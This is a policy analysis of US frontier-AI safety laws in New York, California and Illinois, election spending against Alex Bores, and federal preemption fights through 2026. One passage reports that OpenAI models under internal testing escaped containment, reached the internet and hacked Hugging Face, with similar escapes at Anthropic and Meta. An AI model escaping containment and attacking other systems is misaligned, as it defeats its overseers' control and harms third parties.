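Lobbying continued for six months after the legislature passed the bill because Hochul could still demand changes. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the network's RAISE ads appeared more than six million times on Google alone. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one.

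Bores said he had shown the largest AI companies two drafts of the bill before introducing it, and that some had engaged seriously. But he complained that Californian venture capitalists had declined to suggest changes and then paid to kill the bill.

Both sides raised money for Hochul. Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the industry association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Bores held one that raised $250,000.

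In the second week of December, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Sources told Lapowsky that this went further than Tech:NYC had asked, because the association preferred some of the RAISE wording. Its president, Julie Samuels, nevertheless made the best case for copying California. She said in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that similar rules in the two states would in effect create a national standard.

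An anonymous source told Lapowsky that a hostile super PAC had "scared" the governor. The governor's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. The timing suggests that the super PAC may have influenced her, but no public evidence settles whether it did, and she could have wanted uniform rules for other reasons.

The parents' letter to Hochul, which the Tech Oversight Project helped to organise, described the June text as stopping the release of a model that encourages self-harm in minors. That was a stretch, because the ban on release concerned mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and a chatbot that harms children one at a time would probably not have met the definition. The letter may have shown that AI regulation had a constituency, but the bill left out much of what worried these parents.

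In the last week, Bores and Gounardes got back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and won higher fines for repeat violations, an oversight office and two changes of wording. Developers must now describe their safety measures in "detail" and explain how they will handle risks instead of how they "approach" them, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The two lawmakers lost the ban on dangerous releases and the test based on computing costs. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling" for AI safety.

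The office is probably the most valuable of these gains because it can write rules, so it might add duties later without another fight in the legislature. Large developers already had to publish safety frameworks under California's law, and a New York copy of that law would have added little except a second enforcer.

### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

The super PAC is called Leading the Future. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. By June 2026, Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

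Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, was its first named target. Its affiliate Think Big released an attack ad on the RAISE Act the same week Hochul sent her draft, more than six months before the primary.

On 23 June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, according to City & State (2026). Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million against him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* put spending on his side, by groups with ties to Anthropic and other supporters, at $19.26 million. Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" and said they had spent over $10 million, which is higher than the other published figures.

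Bores's loss is weak evidence that industry money beat him, since his own side had more than twice as much. Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Fortune (2026) concluded that week that AI companies had got very little for their money in 35 elections across the country. Other legislators may still have taken the $8 million as a warning that sponsoring an AI bill could bring heavy spending against them, and they could have drawn that lesson even if Bores had won.

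### The first year of SB 53

None of the opponents' predictions has been fully tested, because the June version of New York's RAISE Act never took effect and the final version does not apply until January 2027. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and no developer appears to have withdrawn a model from the state because of it.

Developers have published more about their safety practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that already had frontier safety policies in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

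TensorFeed, a small AI news site, pointed out that both companies now keep two documents, one written for the law and a voluntary policy that they can change more freely. This lets a company put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where California may find them harder to enforce. In July FLI's assessors found fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but with "weak teeth". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticized some of the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

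In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog that had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, made the first public accusation of a breach. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It seems that a developer that writes its own rules can also clarify what they mean when it needs to. California's attorney general does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

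A more serious test came in late July, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, so its disclosure was voluntary.

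The state told Pho that the hack, in which two models broke into another company's systems, fell below the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The June RAISE text required only evidence of an increased risk, so it might well have covered the hack.

The AI Alliance had predicted that transparency rules would create paperwork and do "little or nothing" for safety. After the Hugging Face hack, this prediction looks better founded than the prediction of an exodus. But the Alliance was arguing for no law, and the gap that the hack exposed is a reason for a broader law. The Chamber of Progress's claim that there was no "demonstrated urgency" now looks much weaker.

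### Audits in Illinois and second thoughts in California

By then, Illinois had gone further than either California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue test as the other two states. Its maximum penalties are identical to New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

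The Illinois law adds an audit requirement, which California's legislature had deleted. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for staff and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

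OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticised it over liability, standards and its effects on open-source work, according to Particle News. An auditor can catch a company that breaks the commitments in its framework, but auditing compliance does little to fix commitments that are too weak.

In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed one law creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a state register of AI auditors.

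The recommendations that followed on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 1047 contained no such cap. These are proposals and do not yet bind any company.

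*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and twelve others, defended SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It also called for better reporting of serious incidents and stronger outside assessment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, had helped lead Newsom's original expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its new office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public may learn little from the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's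 public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted.

OpenAI and Anthropic have said they support the final version of the RAISE Act. But at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to holding back a model that had failed independent safety tests, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The provision Hochul removed would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

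## Should Washington override the states?

Congress could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law with a single statute. Under the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole subject. Both are forms of preemption. Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws, and President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order.

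### The case for one national rule

A company trains a frontier model once and sells access to the same model in every state. It can't sensibly build separate versions for New York and California, so a state that regulates how developers build and test models in effect regulates them for the whole country.

Supporters of preemption object partly to the cost of complying with separate state laws. Even if all fifty legislatures wanted the same thing, developers would have to deal with fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting offices. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that experience with earlier digital technologies had shown such a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". He concluded that a federal AI law would help only if it displaced state rules.

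They also object that if California's rules become everybody's, Texans will live under a law made by legislators they can't vote out. This complaint would be fair even if the California law were excellent.

Competition with China is another argument for federal preemption, because complying with many state regimes could slow American developers down. Washington is also better placed than any state to judge some of the threats, such as foreign theft of model weights, because it has the intelligence agencies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubted that Congress needed to preempt state AI laws across the board. But it thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate, and saw national security as an obvious place to begin.

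Some supporters want only temporary preemption. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to preempt certain state laws while it worked out a lasting national framework.

The complaint about cost is weaker against these two laws than against state AI laws in general, because New York copied most of California's text. An opinion article in Fortune (2026), written after Illinois joined California and New York, argued that the three states were more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than a fifty-state patchwork. But the Texans in the example would object to a national standard written in Sacramento. The worry about China seems weakest here, because it is hard to see how disclosure duties would make the US lose its lead.

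### No rules in place of the state rules

FLI and state officials mostly replied that Congress had no replacement for the state laws. It had passed no safety law for frontier models, so removing the state laws would leave developers with no such rules. FLI's chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, told the Washington Post that AI companies would then face fewer rules than a Washington nail salon, according to FLI's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025).

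Forty state attorneys general warned Congress in 2025 that a moratorium would take away rights that consumers already had. A group of 260 state lawmakers wrote that it would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. State officials want to keep their own powers, so their opposition is unsurprising. The number of Republicans in the group is more telling, because the proposal came from Republicans in Congress.

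Not all of their evidence helped the states. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, state representatives Bahner, Elkins and Priestley cited a poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. The poll shows demand for regulation, but it hardly shows that voters want to leave it to states such as Minnesota and Vermont.

Some opponents of these proposals would accept a federal standard if it were strong enough. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, wrote that preemption can be appropriate when it is narrow and comes with strong federal protections. Its model was the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards are a minimum and states may go further. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed a House draft in 2026 but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent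 first step".

A federal minimum that states can exceed doesn't solve the problem that supporters of preemption want to fix, though, because the strictest large state still sets the rule for a product sold nationwide. Only a federal maximum gives developers a single set of rules, and that is safe only if Congress sets the maximum high enough and keeps revising it. Much of the dispute is about whether Congress can be trusted to do that for a technology that changes every few months.

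### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. People disputed its scope, but LawAI thought it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law on AI. The Center for American Progress explained that a moratorium, unlike ordinary preemption, pauses state power without requiring a federal standard in its place. Under the moratorium, Newsom could still have signed SB 53 that September, but California could not have enforced it until 2035.

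Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no real bearing on the budget, so the moratorium's supporters turned it into a funding condition. Under the text that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) opposed, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Each state could legally have kept its laws by giving up the money, but a poor rural state would probably have found that much harder than California.

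In late June, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws and other laws of general application. But a coalition of more than 130 organisations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, pointed out that states would have to prove that an exempted law placed no "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had filed an amendment to remove the whole provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

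FLI released a video advertisement against the moratorium before the vote. Afterwards, Max Tegmark told TIME that the result showed "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". The 99 votes for removal exaggerate that opposition, because at least one came from a senator who still wanted the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it once his compromise had collapsed.

Resistance from state Republicans probably mattered more than any advertisement. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, speaking for a majority of Republican governors, said the US had to beat China on AI but would fail if it sacrificed its people's health and safety.

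Other organisations led the public campaign. Encode AI (2025), Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a letter from more than 140 groups. Common Sense Media also coordinated a petition with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others (*More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, 2025).

Encode signed the broad coalition letter of 19 May to the House, posted as the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), but FLI did not. The signatories claimed that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That claim went too far, because they wrote in the next sentence that general laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination, would become harder to enforce, which means those laws would still have applied.

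### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again on 20 November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year and few members want to vote against it, so attaching a measure to it can help that measure pass when it might fail on its own. Because the clause would have been an ordinary federal statute, its sponsors no longer had to tie it to spending, but they needed 60 votes in the Senate. They had not published the text when LawAI wrote about it, but LawAI thought it might resemble the summer's moratorium.

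FLI gave its newsletter readers an online form for writing to their representatives, and promoted Kleinman's TIME op-ed. It again did not sign the main coalition letter, which the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress organised and more than 250 organisations signed. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) lists Encode and The Tech Oversight Project among the signatories, but not FLI.

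Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Kleinman credited a public backlash, "particularly among conservative state lawmakers", according to the Future of Life Institute.

FLI also paid for lobbying in Washington. Its filings through the law firm Dentons total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to congress.wiki, which compiles federal disclosure filings. The filings cover AI policy and related technology issues in general, so the total doesn't show how much FLI spent on preemption. It is much smaller than the $8.15 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores alone.

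### Why an executive order can't repeal a state law

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after the states have paid for their networks. The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the law it enforces overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would also override them.

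An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. The supremacy clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws precedence over state law, and a president can't make a law alone. Each part of the order therefore depends on the authority of the courts or Congress. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. A regulator can override state rules only within the powers Congress has given it, and a condition on federal grants generally has to be based on the statute that created them.

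Kleinman called the order "a gift for Silicon Valley oligarchs" and said it had no democratic mandate. FLI's legal assessment was calmer. Jones (2026) wrote in *Statement* that without Congress the order was "fairly weak".

It could still put pressure on states. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law with extensive duties for developers. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within three days a court blocked enforcement. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counted this as the task force's first win. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter law to replace the act.

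However, the court never decided whether the old law was valid. Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions before the executive order, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in September 2025, so the lawsuit may only have sped up a retreat that had already begun. The White House also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

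The FTC voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only state the agency's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree.

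Despite the order, New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast described two lawsuits, both against Colorado. The article doesn't list every case, so there could also be a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The commitments that AI companies signed with the federal government in September 2026 don't displace either law, because they are not statutes.

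### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws. Kleinman replied that a framework with "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails" was not serious about protecting Americans. His statement leaves open whether he would accept preemption with such guardrails.

Later proposals offered more in return. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. More than 200 state legislators from both parties urged Congress to drop the three-year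 ban, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place child protection laws and rules for companies that merely use AI. The bill is narrower than the executive order, but the three subjects it covers are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The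 word "new" might exempt existing duties, in which case those laws would stay in force but states could not add to them in these areas.

On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. If a federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident but required yearly audits, New York's law would be stricter on the deadline but weaker on audits.

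The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Cantwell, might preempt state laws without mentioning them. In the same Washington Legal Foundation article (WLF, 2026), Jung argues that the bill would let federal agencies regulate the whole field of AI, leaving the states no room. This seems doubtful, because the bill relies on a federal centre that helps agencies develop voluntary practices, and courts usually look for binding federal rules before they conclude that Congress has excluded the states.

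Senate negotiators were also working on a much stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

This draft poses a dilemma for FLI. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary review of some frontier models before release. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Aguirre, by then FLI's president, welcomed the order but asked for a mandatory review with the power to block models. The Senate draft would grant much of that request but remove the state laws that FLI had supported. Kleinman's words about guardrails are compatible with such a trade but don't commit FLI to it.

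### The November elections and FLI's own bill

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Two days after the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement* that voters had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI, and that "the AI reckoning is here".

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, were more careful and thought it unclear how much AI had affected the results. A political action committee that backs AI and data centre regulation won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption or the cost of living. The question also combined two issues, so the 56% would include a voter who was angry about a nearby data centre but had no opinion on SB 53.

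A Democratic House will probably not pass a moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them, but Trump could veto any federal law that he considers too strict. The fight in 2027 is more likely to be over how much protection Congress must offer before it may displace state law.

On 4 December 2026, FLI published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, written by Hamza Chaudhry. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. This is far stricter than any of the three state laws. FLI's summary of the bill does not mention state law, so it is unclear whether FLI would accept losing SB 53 and the RAISE Act in exchange for it.
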